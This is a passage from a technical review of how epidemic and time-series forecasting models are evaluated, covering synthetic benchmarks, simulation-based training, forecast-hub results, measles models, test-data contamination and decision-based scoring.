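SynTSBench builds its series from simple parts, including 11 trends, such as a straight line and an exponential curve, 10 repeating patterns, and random processes such as the random walk, where each value is the previous one plus a random change. Some tests add noise, outliers or sudden shifts. Others link several variables, such as by making one a delayed copy of another. The most complex group has 16 simulations of systems such as shop sales, web traffic, predators and their prey, and an SIR epidemic. Most series have 5,000 steps. The models receive 96 past values and forecast up to 192 steps ahead.

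Because Tan and colleagues know the generators, they can usually calculate the best possible forecast:

$$\text{best forecast} = \text{predictable part} + \text{average of the random part}$$

The best possible error on a clean sine wave is zero. For a random walk, the best forecast repeats the last value. None of the 15 models beat that naive forecast, which had a mean squared error (MSE) of 5.38. The closest model had an MSE of 5.51, and another, TSMixer, had 84.5.

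Testing against a known signal also shows differences between models that noise would hide. In one test, the noise had ten times the variance of the signal. Among the models that didn't fail badly (all but one), the highest error against the noisy observations was only about 5% above the lowest, but the highest error against the clean signal was more than three times the lowest (0.082 versus 0.025). Scores on real series always include the noise, so models that look equally good on real data may differ in how well they have learned the underlying pattern.

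Tan and colleagues averaged each model's error over the 16 complex simulations and, separately, over eight real datasets. Four of the real datasets come from two electricity transformers, each recorded at two intervals. The other four cover electricity consumption, exchange rates, road traffic and weather. The researchers call the correlation between the synthetic and real results "remarkably strong" but give no coefficient. The Spearman correlation calculated from their published ranks is 0.85. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of 13 models has a standard deviation of 0.29, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

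Most of the agreement, however, is at the two ends of the ranking. TexFilter, TimeMixer and PaiFilter lead both lists in the same order, and Autoformer, SegRNN and TSMixer fill the last three places in both. Among the seven models in between, the correlation is only 0.14. Removing the extremes lowers most correlations, but in practice the simulations helped identify models to try and models to avoid, and were little help in ordering the rest. The matching order of the top three may also be partly luck, since their real errors differ by at most 1.5% and the researchers do not report how much results vary between runs.

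The agreement also depends on using many simulations. The table gives the ranks of six models on three of the simpler tests, on the 16 simulations and on the real data:

| Model (rank among 13) | Sum of ten sine waves | Random walk | Copy delayed by 48 steps | 16 simulations | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TexFilter | 2 | 6 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| TimeMixer | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| TimesNet | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
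| DLinear | 1 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 10 |
| SegRNN | 12 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 11 |
| TSMixer | 4 | 13 | 2 | 11 | 13 |
| **Correlation with real ranking, all 13 models** | **0.30** | **0.49** | **−0.31** | **0.85** | – |

Each of the simpler tests has a different winner, and none of those winners ranks above ninth on real data. Averaging over 16 simulations reduces the influence of a model's strength on one kind of series. The simulations also mix trends, cycles and noise, as the real datasets do. Either difference could explain why rankings on the simulations carry over better, and the results cannot separate the two. An average can still depend heavily on one case: almost half of SegRNN's total error on the 16 simulations came from the one that simulates supply, demand and price.

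A narrow test can still explain why a model fails. Tan and colleagues used a triangle wave that moves between 1 and −1 and repeats every 400 steps. A model given only 96 steps of a straight slope can predict the turn only from the current level. Most of the models missed the turn because they rescale their input to a standard average and spread, which removes the level. TSMixer, which does not rescale, predicted the turn correctly, and iTransformer improved greatly once the researchers removed its rescaling.

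TSMixer nevertheless came last on the real data. Rescaling helps when a series drifts to levels that were rare in training, so the lack of rescaling that helped TSMixer with the triangle wave may have hurt it there. This trade-off matters when forecasting an epidemic, because the number of people already infected helps to determine when cases will peak.

### How far the result extends to case counts

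A correlation of 0.85 on these datasets is weak evidence about outbreaks. Most of the real series come from instruments that record a value at fixed intervals, so the values aren't delayed by a laboratory backlog or revised later. The series are thousands of steps long, and many have daily cycles that repeat hundreds of times in the training data. London's first wave produced about 22 weekly values. These models need 96 values as input, which would take almost two years of weekly reports to collect.

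The SIR simulation does little to fill the gap, because five models tie for the lowest MSE on it (0.0019) and it therefore cannot show which of them is best. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests do not cover systems whose rules change over time. The fall in contacts in March 2020 was such a change, and it probably caused much of the error in the London forecasts.

### Opposite verdicts on linear models

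DLinear is a linear model, so its forecasts are weighted sums of past values. In SynTSBench, it had the lowest error on seven of the ten repeating patterns, and its error on sums of sine waves was practically zero. Haque, Goudar and colleagues (2026) came to the opposite conclusion in *TimeSynth*, where they report that linear models reduce complex signals to a simple oscillation or sometimes a flat average.

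Haque and colleagues wanted a more realistic generator, so they took its parameters from real recordings. One family of signals imitates pulse measurements with a sine wave whose size and average level drift:

$$s(t) = (1 + \epsilon t)\,\sin(2\pi f t + \phi) + at$$

Here $f$ is the frequency, $\phi$ the starting position in the cycle, $\epsilon$ the growth of the oscillation and $a$ the trend. Another family imitates electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, with a rhythm that speeds up and slows down:

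$$s(t) = A\,\sin\!\big(2\pi f t + \beta \sin(2\pi f_m t)\big) + c$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is how strongly the rhythm varies (not a transmission rate) and $f_m$ is how often the variation repeats. Each series in the last family is the sum of two such signals.

The researchers gave 12 models 50 past values and had them predict the next 100. On clean signals, the three linear models had mean absolute errors between 0.079 and 0.089, while the best nonlinear model had 0.011. But Autoformer, which is also nonlinear, had an error of 0.089 and was the worst of all 12 at matching the signals' frequency and timing.

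A property of sine waves explains how both studies can be right. If a wave turns by an angle $\omega$ at each step, then

$$x_{t+1} = 2\cos(\omega)\,x_t - x_{t-1}$$

Each value of a sine wave is an exact weighted sum of the previous two. A sum of ten sine waves follows a similar rule with 20 past values, fewer than the 96 that DLinear receives. The weights depend only on the frequencies. SynTSBench trains a model on the first part of a series and tests it on the last part of the same series, so the frequencies stay the same and the learned weights remain correct.

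Haque and colleagues instead trained on 70 signals and tested on 20 others with different parameters. In the drifting family, the frequency varies from 0.085 to 0.11 cycles per step, so the weight $2\cos(\omega)$ must be 1.72 for the slowest signal and 1.54 for the fastest. A linear model, however, applies the same weights to every signal. With 50 past values, a compromise set of weights can work for the next few steps, but over 100 steps the slowest signal completes 8.5 cycles and the fastest 11. A nonlinear model can estimate the frequency from its input and adjust the forecast.

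The changing rhythm of the other two families makes the task harder, but it is probably not the main cause, because the linear models made their largest amplitude errors on the drifting family, whose frequency is constant within each signal. Each value in a single drifting signal is an exact linear function of six past values. If the explanation is right, DLinear should forecast such a signal almost perfectly after training on its earlier part. Neither study ran this test.

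The right test therefore depends on how someone will use the model. SynTSBench tests the situation of a forecaster who has one long series with a stable rhythm. TimeSynth is closer to the problem of a forecaster who trains a model on past outbreaks and applies it to a new one with a different reproduction number.

Haque and colleagues took parameters from real recordings but never forecast the recordings themselves, so their study doesn't show whether the models would rank the same way on real signals. Their formulas also limit how realistic the synthetic series are. For example, a sine wave fitted to a heartbeat has a plausible frequency but leaves out the heartbeat's sharp spikes.

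They do make a fair objection to tests on real data, arguing that linear models owe much of their reputation to a narrow set of real benchmarks, in which models train and test on the same signals. Half of the eight real datasets in SynTSBench, for example, come from two electricity transformers. If a synthetic ranking disagrees with a real one, the real benchmark may be the less representative of the two.

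### A reversal caused by artificial text

The ranking of methods reversed completely on a larger and more varied set of real series. In *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared three methods on an older benchmark, Context is Key (CiK), and on their own, TimesX. Both benchmarks provide a series and some related text. TimesFM-2.5, a Google model pretrained on many time series, uses only the numbers. Gemini-2.0-Flash, an older Google language model, uses the numbers and the text. In the third method, CodeRev, Gemini writes code that revises TimesFM's forecast to account for the text.

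On CiK, CodeRev ranked first, Gemini second and TimesFM last. The order reversed on TimesX, where errors relative to a naive baseline that repeats the value from one season earlier were 0.645 for TimesFM, 0.650 for Gemini and 0.713 for CodeRev. TimesFM and Gemini are so close that another sample could easily swap them. CodeRev's fall from first to last is more convincing, because its revisions made TimesFM's forecasts about 11% worse.

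In CiK, which Liu and colleagues label synthetic, the artificial part is mainly the text. The series are real, but people wrote the descriptions by hand, and the benchmark's makers then altered some of the numbers to match. If a text states that a shop will close for three days, and sales are zero on those days, a few lines of code can correct the forecast perfectly. Real news rarely states the effect so exactly. For example, one TimesX text reports that oil-producing countries had extended their output cuts, and the forecaster has to judge how much this will change the price of petrol.

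CiK therefore mostly tests whether a method can follow precise instructions. That ability is useful but explains little of the difference between forecasts when the text is vague. Liu and colleagues recommend using both kinds of benchmark, with the synthetic ones testing specific skills.

TimesX contains 190 series, and its main comparison uses only dates after the models' training data ends, to avoid testing models on answers they have already seen. Liu and colleagues also found that rankings based on fewer than 20 series were unstable, which supports the objection to narrow real benchmarks. However, TimesX consists of weekly internet search trends and daily prices and exchange rates, with no disease case counts. An extended version adds five rare diseases, but it also uses search trends for these because the researchers had not yet found reliable, regularly updated case counts.

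### Simulations as training data

A simulation can be useful for training models even if testing on it ranks them badly. *RealPDEBench* (Hu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs measurements of five physical systems with simulations run at the same settings. Four of the systems involve water: a fixed cylinder in a current, a cylinder moved by a motor, a cylinder free to vibrate, and a foil. The fifth is a flame in a burner. The researchers tracked the water by filming tiny laser-lit particles, and measured the light from the flame. Together, the measurements and simulations form 736 records, each with more than 2,000 frames.

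Hu and colleagues trained models on measurements alone, on simulations alone, or on simulations followed by measurements, and tested them all on measurements. The simulations differed noticeably from the measurements because the equations and their numerical solution were approximate and the measurements were noisy. Even so, training on simulations first consistently improved accuracy and let the models learn faster from the measurements.

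The three tasks score models only on measurements, so they don't show whether a ranking on the simulated flows would carry over. A network trained on an imperfect simulation can learn general patterns and then correct the mistakes it picked up by training on real data. But if researchers choose a model by its score on the same simulation, nothing corrects the simulation's mistakes. The PINN in the London study wasn't corrected this way either, because fitting it to the real deaths left the network's weights unchanged.

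Giving every model the same synthetic training data may look fair but change their ranking, because the data can help some models and harm others. Cazaux, Ásgeirsson and Stefánsson (2026), in *Does Synthetic Data Help?*, added synthetic series to the training data of five models and tested them on seven real datasets. When the models already had all the real training data, the additions increased the error in 67% of trials. TimesNet improved in 67% of its trials and iTransformer in 71%, but DLinear improved in only 7%. With equal amounts of real and synthetic data, DLinear's error rose by an average of 19%.

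Training on synthetic series helps more when real data are scarce. In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) tested this on M4, a standard collection of mostly business and economic series. When only a few dozen real observations were available, a network trained on synthetic series had errors up to 34% lower than the same network trained on the real ones. With the full history, the network trained on real data had lower errors at every frequency, from hourly to yearly. A classical statistical method beat both in nine of the ten combinations of frequency and history length.

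Models trained on their synthetic series did badly on hourly data, and the researchers found that the series had no daily cycles. Correcting this one omission reduced the error by 43–63%. It was easy to find because hourly data are well known to tend to have a daily pattern. Omissions in a simulated epidemic are harder to find because nobody has a complete list of the patterns it should contain.

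### A generator that no competitor shares

A synthetic test is more informative if the data aren't generated from the equations of any model being compared. *The RAPIDD ebola forecasting challenge* (Viboud, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the results of an early large test of this kind.

The organisers simulated four outbreaks inspired by the West African epidemic of 2014–15, using a detailed model that followed individual people. The outbreaks differed in how strongly health workers intervened and in how complete and accurate the reports were. The competitors received data at five dates in each outbreak and had to forecast 140 quantities in all, including weekly cases up to four weeks ahead, the timing of the peak and the final size.

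Among the eight modelling approaches compared, more complex models were not more accurate. The best forecasts of weekly cases came from models with few parameters, fitted to a short and recent part of the outbreak. A weighted average of all eight approaches did better than any one of them, and much better than a basic autoregressive model. Just before the peak, estimates of the outbreak's final size were within 20% of the true value. But every approach did badly on the fourth outbreak, where the epidemic was uncontrolled and the reports were very noisy.

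Part of this lesson fits the London results, where the PINN's errors fell when the researchers used only the last five weeks of data. On TimesX, too, a simple average of the TimesFM and Gemini forecasts had the lowest error of the 13 methods tested. A general lesson like this is more likely to carry over than the exact order of eight models, especially since the challenge included poor data and interventions, which a constant-rate SIR simulation leaves out.

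### Several generators for every model

A single unfamiliar generator can still happen to suit one candidate model. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing every model on data from several generators. Some should match a candidate's equations, to show how well that model works when its assumptions hold, and at least one should match no candidate's equations.

In the following invented example, each number is a model's error divided by the lowest error in its row:

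| Generator | SIR model, constant rate | SEIR model, changing rate | Autoregressive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIR, constant rate | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| SEIR, changing rate | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Individual people, with reporting delays | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Each model has the lowest error in one row, so a researcher who used a single generator could have recommended any of them. With the whole table, a researcher who doesn't know which generator is closest to reality might choose the SEIR model, because its error is never more than 1.5 times the lowest in any row. One who is confident that the real outbreak resembles the series in the last row should choose the autoregressive model. The generators need to differ in ways that matter, since ten versions of an SIR epidemic would mostly repeat the same test.

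To measure the effect of one change, such as a sudden drop in reporting, it helps to apply it to the same simulated series. Sprangers and colleagues designed their software to do this. It generates the original series first, then adds outliers, missing values or sudden shifts separately. If a model's errors on the two versions each have a standard deviation of 10% and a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is

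$$\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2 - 2 \times 0.8 \times 10 \times 10} \approx 6.3\%$$

With unrelated series, it would be 14.1%. The researcher would then need five times as many series to measure the effect equally well.

### Putting real features into a simulation

A semi-synthetic test combines features of real data with a known truth. For an outbreak, a researcher could build one in five steps:

1. Estimate from a real outbreak how the transmission rate changed over time.
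2. Simulate infections with this rate, preferably using equations that no candidate contains.
3. Turn the infections into reported cases, using the delays, weekday pattern and overdispersion estimated from a real agency's records.
4. Save the series as it would have looked on each forecasting date, with the latest days still incomplete.
5. Check that the result resembles real counts, for example in the size of its weekly changes and in how errors on neighbouring days are related.

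In a simulated epidemic, the researcher knows the true number of infections and transmission rate on every day, but the models are still tested on realistic data. The fraction of infections that are reported remains a problem, because it often cannot be determined from case counts alone. The best solution is to repeat the test with several plausible fractions. If a model ranks first at both 10% and 50% reporting, the researcher does not need to know which fraction is right.

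Inserting a real transmission curve avoids the convenient shapes that experimenters tend to choose, such as a constant rate or a smooth wave. Engsig-Karup (2026), in *Conformalized Physics-Informed Weak Regression for Parameter Estimation in Epidemic Models*, used a published benchmark with four cases of changing transmission, including an Italian one based on a real curve. The method represents the transmission rate as a sum of smooth, overlapping bumps $B_k$ with unknown heights $c_k$:

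$$\beta(t) = \sum_k c_k\, B_k(t)$$

The heights enter the epidemic equations linearly, so the method can find them by least squares, without training a network. Like the weak form of sparse regression, it works with integrals of the equations. In three of the four cases it was more accurate than the PINNs, mostly by a factor of 10 to 100, and in the noisiest case it was at least as good. It took milliseconds, while the PINNs took tens of minutes.

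The test represents transmission more realistically than the rest of the epidemic. Both methods still received the correct form of the equations, as in the comparison of PINNs with MAGI. The lead was also narrower in the noisiest case, which is a reason for caution because real counts can be noisier than typical test data.

A transmission curve from a real outbreak also carries over the assumptions of the model used to estimate it. If that was an SIR model, simulating with SIR equations brings back much of the inverse crime. Because the curve is fixed, it cannot respond to events in the simulation. If the researcher reran the Italian epidemic with ten times as many initial infections, people would probably become cautious sooner, but the simulated transmission rate would still follow the original timetable. The curve is therefore safest in simulations that stay close to the outbreak it came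 from.

### Using simulations to set intervals

Engsig-Karup also uses simulations to decide how wide the intervals for a model's parameters should be. The program simulates many epidemics with known parameters, adds noise like that in the data, and applies the same estimation method to each. It compares the errors with the method's own rough estimate of its uncertainty. For example, if 90% of the simulated epidemics have no error as large as 2.3 times this estimate, the 90% intervals extend 2.3 times the estimate on either side. The program also widens the intervals when the equations fit the data poorly.

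In 88 simulated settings, the 90% intervals contained all the true parameters 87–92% of the time. Engsig-Karup also applied a version of the method to a real influenza outbreak at a boarding school in 1978. Its 95% intervals overlapped those of an earlier Bayesian analysis, which is reassuring but does not test coverage.

Engsig-Karup states that the coverage guarantee does not extend to model faults that the simulations leave out. If the simulated epidemics all have a constant transmission rate but people in the real one change their behaviour, the intervals can be much too narrow even though they passed every synthetic test.

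## Judging and choosing models on real series when the truth is unknown

A simulation can show how a model performs under known difficulties, but only real data contain the difficulties that nobody thought to simulate. The main test on real data is how well a model forecasts later observations. The conclusion depends on the choice of data, forecast horizons, comparison models and metrics, and it is best to make these choices before anyone sees the results.

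### Setting up a test on past data

For each forecast, the model should receive the data as they stood on the forecast date, with the latest days incomplete and errors uncorrected. Corrected figures leave out errors like England's missing cases in autumn 2020, so a model tested on them will probably get too good a score.

Forecast hubs avoid the problem because their teams submit forecasts every week, before anyone knows the outcome. Retrospective studies need archived copies of the data to avoid it. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2026), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, had a language model write forecasting programs and improve them step by step. Their forecasting program had an average WIS of 26 for US COVID-19 admissions in the 2024–25 season, compared with 29 for the official hub's ensemble, which combines the forecasts of many teams (lower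 is better). But the study used data available on 1 May 2025. If these included later corrections to earlier weeks, the program used more accurate data than the hub's teams had during the season, which may explain part of its 10% lead.

The outcome data should be fixed at one version too. In its *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) scored flu forecasts against hospital admissions data published on 3 May 2024, and left out the Massachusetts forecasts from one date because of doubts about the data. The reference model should also stay the same. The European COVID-19 hub switched its ensemble from the mean of the teams' forecasts to the median, so *The influence of ensemble size and composition* uses an ensemble reconstructed with the median on every date.

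The forecast horizon used to test a model should match the decision the forecast will inform. FluSight collects forecasts for the current week and the next three. Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) criticise older benchmarks for using the same long horizon, such as 720 steps, on very different series. In their own benchmark, TIME, they set each horizon according to how people use the forecast. The length of the training window also matters, and the modeller should choose it using only data from before the test period. Aygün and colleagues selected each program by its accuracy over six weeks and then scored it on the period that followed.

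Every test should include a forecast that repeats the last value and, for a seasonal disease, one that repeats last year's value for the same week. ARIMA is harder to beat only if it is set up well. In *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, ARIMA models had errors at least 21% higher than the last-value baseline when trained on the short record of US flu admissions, but 11–22% lower when trained on an extended record. Beating the models trained on the short record would therefore have meant very little. *EpiCastBench* (2026), which presents a collection of real epidemic datasets, leaves most settings of its reference models at their defaults and acknowledges that tuning could improve them, so narrowly beating them is also weak evidence that a model is good.

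How errors are averaged can change which model ranks first. An error of 10% means hundreds of admissions in a large state and only a few in a small one, so large states dominate a plain average. CDC therefore scored the logarithms of the counts and left out the national forecasts. It also excluded models that had submitted less than 75% of the required forecasts. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that a neural model called Influpaint ranked first of 36 by average WIS in 2024–25 but eleventh by WIS relative to the baseline. The *season summary 2025* from Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, lists a different model as the best by WIS that season and a third as the best by MAE. The two sources presumably cover different sets of weeks, places or models.

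A season's average also hides when the errors occurred, so it helps to report growth, peak and decline separately. In *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, a model that fitted a cubic curve contributed least to combined flu forecasts around the peak, because it tended to project roughly exponential change. Models with flat forecasts did well there, but a flat line is about right at the top of any curve and would be a poor guide in other weeks. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) warn in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* that scoring only the turning points can reward a model that always predicts sharp changes, even when none occur. The results by phase should therefore be reported with the overall score.

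### Why 50 forecasts of one wave are not 50 tests

Suppose two models each make 50 forecasts of the same wave, and someone averages the difference between their errors. If the differences were independent, the average would be quite precise. But a model that overshoots this week will probably overshoot next week too. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between differences that are $k$ forecasts apart, the $n$ forecasts carry as much information as this many independent ones:

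$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours that fades as $0.8^k$, the denominator is 8.2, so 50 forecasts are worth about six.

Even six independent forecasts describe only one wave, and the next wave may favour the other model. Let $\tau$ be the standard deviation of the models' true difference from wave to wave, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of single differences within a wave, and $W$ the number of waves. The standard error of the average is then

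$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{W}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}\right)}$$

If $\tau$ is 15 percentage points and $\sigma$ is 30, one wave gives a standard error of about 19 points. Adding forecasts from the same wave cannot reduce it below 15, but using four independent waves reduces it to about 10.

Qiao and colleagues reduce the overlap between forecasts by moving the forecast date forward by a full horizon each time. With a four-week horizon, a 24-week test period then gives 6 forecasts instead of 21 overlapping ones. These 6 share no targets, but they can still all come from one wave.

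Testing on more regions adds less evidence than it would if the regions were independent, because neighbouring regions share variants, holidays and weather. Aygün and colleagues also compared dozens of their programs with the hub ensemble, and 14 beat it. Each program made 624 forecasts, covering 52 jurisdictions and four horizons, but from only three dates. With so many programs compared, a few might have beaten the ensemble in those weeks by luck.

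To judge the uncertainty more fairly, a forecaster can leave out one whole season or region at a time and check whether the ranking of models holds. With neural models, the forecaster also needs to compare runs from several random starts, because each start can produce a different forecast. If a model's lead over a rival is smaller than the spread between its own runs, the two are effectively tied.

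### What the forecast hubs found

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub remains one of the largest tests on real data. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 of its models on weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021, using 556,050 predictions for 55 locations. One model was a baseline that repeated the last value, and 18 of the other 27 had a lower weighted interval score (WIS) than this baseline.

The hub's ensemble did best, with a WIS 39% below the baseline's, compared with 37% and 36% below for the two best individual models. The ensemble stood out for its consistency. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location and the only one to rank in the top half for more than 75% of its forecasts. It was rarely the best for any single forecast, though, and every model was the best for at least one.

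Coverage was usually too low. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained 90% of the outcomes, but those of three models contained only 31–34%. One model's WIS was 25% below the baseline's even though its 95% intervals contained just 52% of the outcomes. An agency that uses intervals to plan for bad cases would need to know about such low coverage. The ensemble also tended to predict too few deaths while they were rising and too many while they were falling.

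Later evaluations cover hospital admissions for influenza. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* and CDC's report on the following season give these results:

| Evaluation | Models that beat the last-value baseline | Rank of the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| US COVID-19 deaths, 2020–21 | 18 of 27 | 1st |
| US flu admissions, 2021–22 | 6 of 23 | 2nd |
| US flu admissions, 2022–23 | 12 of 18 | 5th |
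| US flu admissions, 2023–24 | 19 of 28 | 2nd |

In 2021–22, most of the models that expert teams built for the task did worse than a baseline that repeated last week's number. So the London result, where a PINN and a mechanistic model both did worse than the baseline, was not unusual.

*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) extended the record to 2024–25. In the three seasons from 2022–23, the WIS of the FluSight ensemble's national forecasts was 30%, 26% and 44% below the baseline's. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) covers 26 European countries over two winters. The RespiCast ensemble also beat the baseline and the individual models in most countries and weeks, but its intervals tended to be too narrow.

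The FluSight ensemble takes the median of the teams' forecasts, regardless of how well each team has done. Frutos and colleagues tested six alternatives that gave more weight to teams with good recent scores. At least one alternative beat the plain median every season, but which one did so varied. At the national level, a weighted mean based on the previous two weeks had a WIS of 6,018 in 2022–23, far worse than the baseline's 3,716. The same method came first in 2024–25. A weighted median based on six weeks led in 2023–24 and was the worst of the six a year later. The means may have done badly because a single team's extreme forecasts can shift a mean a lot but hardly move a median. Frutos and colleagues suggest keeping the plain median until an alternative proves more consistent.

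Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, found that no type of model was consistently best over ten seasons. Statistical models generally did better than mechanistic and machine-learning ones in the earlier seasons, when the target was influenza-like illness, but not consistently in the later seasons, when the target was hospital admissions. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, perhaps because they learned from experience or because weaker teams dropped out.

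A hub ranking therefore applies to a team and its current version of a model as much as to the method. Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and first the next season, and its developers changed the algorithm in between. Delphi calls its submitted model a "moving target" because the group changed it several times during the season.

### Neural networks and a mechanistic model on measles

Hub records of hospital admissions span only a few winters. Measles in England and Wales offers a longer test. Madden, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Deep neural networks for endemic measles dynamics*, used records from 1,452 cities and towns between 1944 and 1965, before widespread vaccination. They compared a neural network with the time-series SIR model (TSIR), which advances in two-week steps. In its usual form, the model is

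$$I_{t+1} = \frac{\beta_t\, S_t\, I_t^{\alpha}}{N}, \qquad S_{t+1} = S_t + B_t - I_{t+1}$$

Here $I_t$ and $S_t$ are numbers of people, $N$ is the population, $B_t$ is the number of births, and $\beta_t$ is a transmission rate that changes with the season. The exponent $\alpha$, usually slightly below 1, allows for uneven mixing.

The network's inputs were past cases in the town, the ten nearest towns and the seven largest cities, and the distances to those towns and cities. For forecasts one step ahead, the network was clearly better than TSIR in small towns and about equal in large cities. Its lead grew for forecasts more than four steps ahead, where it was greatest in large cities.

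The two models did not have the same information, because TSIR treated each place on its own. Measles often died out in small towns and returned from a city, which a model without data from other places cannot foresee. This probably explains much of the network's lead in small towns. It explains the long-range results in large cities less well, since measles could persist there without being reintroduced. Madden and colleagues point out that linking many places within TSIR is statistically difficult. The network's advantage is real for someone choosing between the two tools as they exist, but the comparison doesn't show that the network would beat a mechanistic model with the same inputs.

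The network also had trouble when conditions changed. After the baby boom of the late 1940s, the epidemics shifted from every year to every two years. A network trained only on data from before 1948 largely reproduced this shift up to four steps ahead, but predicted the size of outbreaks poorly beyond that.

### Test data that a model has already seen

Pretrained models bring another risk, which is that their training data may include the test series or reports about it. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on 120 weekly series of internet searches. They kept the series and the instructions the same and compared errors before and after June 2024, when the knowledge of two language models ends. The errors are relative to a naive forecast:

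| Model | Before June 2024 | After June 2024 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash (language model) | 0.514 | 0.594 | About 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (language model) | 0.606 | 0.681 | About 12% |
| TimesFM-2.5 (time-series model) | 0.563 | 0.573 | About 2% |
| Moirai-2.0 (time-series model) | 0.691 | 0.696 | About 1% |

On real data, Gemini was more accurate than TimesFM before the cut-off and less accurate after it. Someone who tested only on the earlier period would have picked the wrong model for future use.

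The two time-series models were trained on neither period, according to the descriptions of their training data, and their stable errors suggest that the later period was not much harder to forecast. The language models may have memorised some of the earlier numbers, or their training text may have covered more of what was happening in the world at the time. Either way, the earlier scores overstate how well the language models forecast an unknown future. A language model trained in 2025 was very probably trained on text about the COVID-19 wave of winter 2020–21, so a test on that wave would overstate its skill in the same way.

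One way to test a pretrained model on data it has not seen is to use only dates after its training cut-off. Another is to use datasets that earlier benchmarks have not included. Qiao and colleagues did this for TIME, which tests 12 pretrained models on 98 forecasting tasks from 50 such datasets. New data stay unseen only until somebody trains a model on them. For epidemics, both methods also reduce the already small number of outbreaks available for testing. In late 2026, for example, a US flu forecaster using a model with a mid-2025 cut-off has only one complete winter to test it on.

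Cleaning the benchmark data can also mislead. Qiao and colleagues removed series that looked like pure noise and replaced extreme outliers with the previous valid value. This is sensible for a faulty sensor, but in case counts it could delete a reporting backlog like England's, which a real forecaster would have had to handle. They also show a TimesFM forecast that had a low average error, 0.662 on the same kind of relative scale, but missed the series' sharp spikes. Plots of individual forecasts are therefore worth checking, especially if the agency has to prepare for the spikes.

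### What forecast scores cannot settle

*Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (Held and Meyer, 2018) lists understanding, control and prediction as aims of epidemic modelling, but a forecast score directly tests only prediction.

The measles study shows how little such a score may reveal about parameters. Madden and colleagues trained two PINNs on cases in London and forecast two years ahead. One received TSIR's reconstruction of the number of susceptible people, while the other had only a rough constraint on that number. Their forecasts had similar correlations with the true cases, 0.88 and 0.84, but the first estimated an $R_0$ of 26.8 and the second 5.7. The first also had a 29% lower MAE, but a gap of that size would hardly lead anyone to suspect a nearly fivefold difference in $R_0$. Madden and colleagues trust the higher value because it broadly agrees with earlier research on measles,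 which is evidence from outside the forecast test.

Questions about interventions are harder still, because a real outbreak happens either with a vaccination campaign or without one, and we can observe only that outcome. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) instead simulates epidemics among 5,000 people under both conditions. For 22 of the 23 models tested, forecasts made with information about the vaccine were more accurate for the vaccinated epidemics than the same model's no-vaccine forecasts. These models therefore captured something about the vaccine's effect, at least in a simulation whose SIR rules and parameters they had been given.

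The model with the best score may not lead to the best decision. Suppose city A will need 60 hospital beds and city B 40, and an agency divides 100 beds in proportion to the forecasts. One model predicts 30 and 20. Its errors add up to 50, but the agency sends 60 beds to A and 40 to B, exactly as needed. Another model predicts 50 and 50. Its errors add up to only 20, but ten people in A go without a bed. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) ranks real forecasts by how well they would have guided such an allocation, and this ranking differs substantially from the one by weighted interval score (WIS). However, the teams did not prepare their forecasts for the allocation score and might have submitted different ones if they had known about it.

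Boettiger (2022), in *The Forecast Trap*, describes a more persistent problem, in which good forecasts keep a manager committed to a bad policy. A simplified version of the fishery example shows how. Suppose a fish stock of size $x$ grows each year by

$$G(x) = r\,x\left(1 - \frac{x}{K}\right)$$

Growth is fastest at $x = K/2$, so the largest lasting harvest comes from keeping the stock there and catching each year's growth. If the true values are $r = 0.4$ and $K = 100$, the best stock is 50, with a yearly catch of 10.

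- Model 1 has $r = 0.2$ and $K = 100$. It predicts a growth of 5 when the true growth is 10, so its forecasts are poor. But it recommends a stock of 50, and the manager who catches everything above that level gets 10 a year.
- Model 2 has $r = 0.56$ and $K = 60$. It recommends a stock of 30 and predicts a growth of 8.4 there, which is exactly right. The manager gets 8.4 a year, keeps a smaller stock and sees every forecast come true.

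While the stock stays at 30, the observations give no sign that a better policy exists. Boettiger's own simulations include random variation and more realistic models. In one simulation, a manager sets fixed fishing levels for a system of five species after measuring only two of them. The model with accurate forecasts led to 38% of the best achievable value, while a model with much worse forecasts came close to the maximum.

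Boettiger simulated a fishery manager who started with 99% confidence in the model that gave the better policy. After one round of comparing forecasts with observations, the manager shifted almost all of that confidence to the other model, and both catches and stocks ended up lower than if the manager had learned nothing from the new data. Expanding the set to 42 candidate models reduced the loss but did not remove it.

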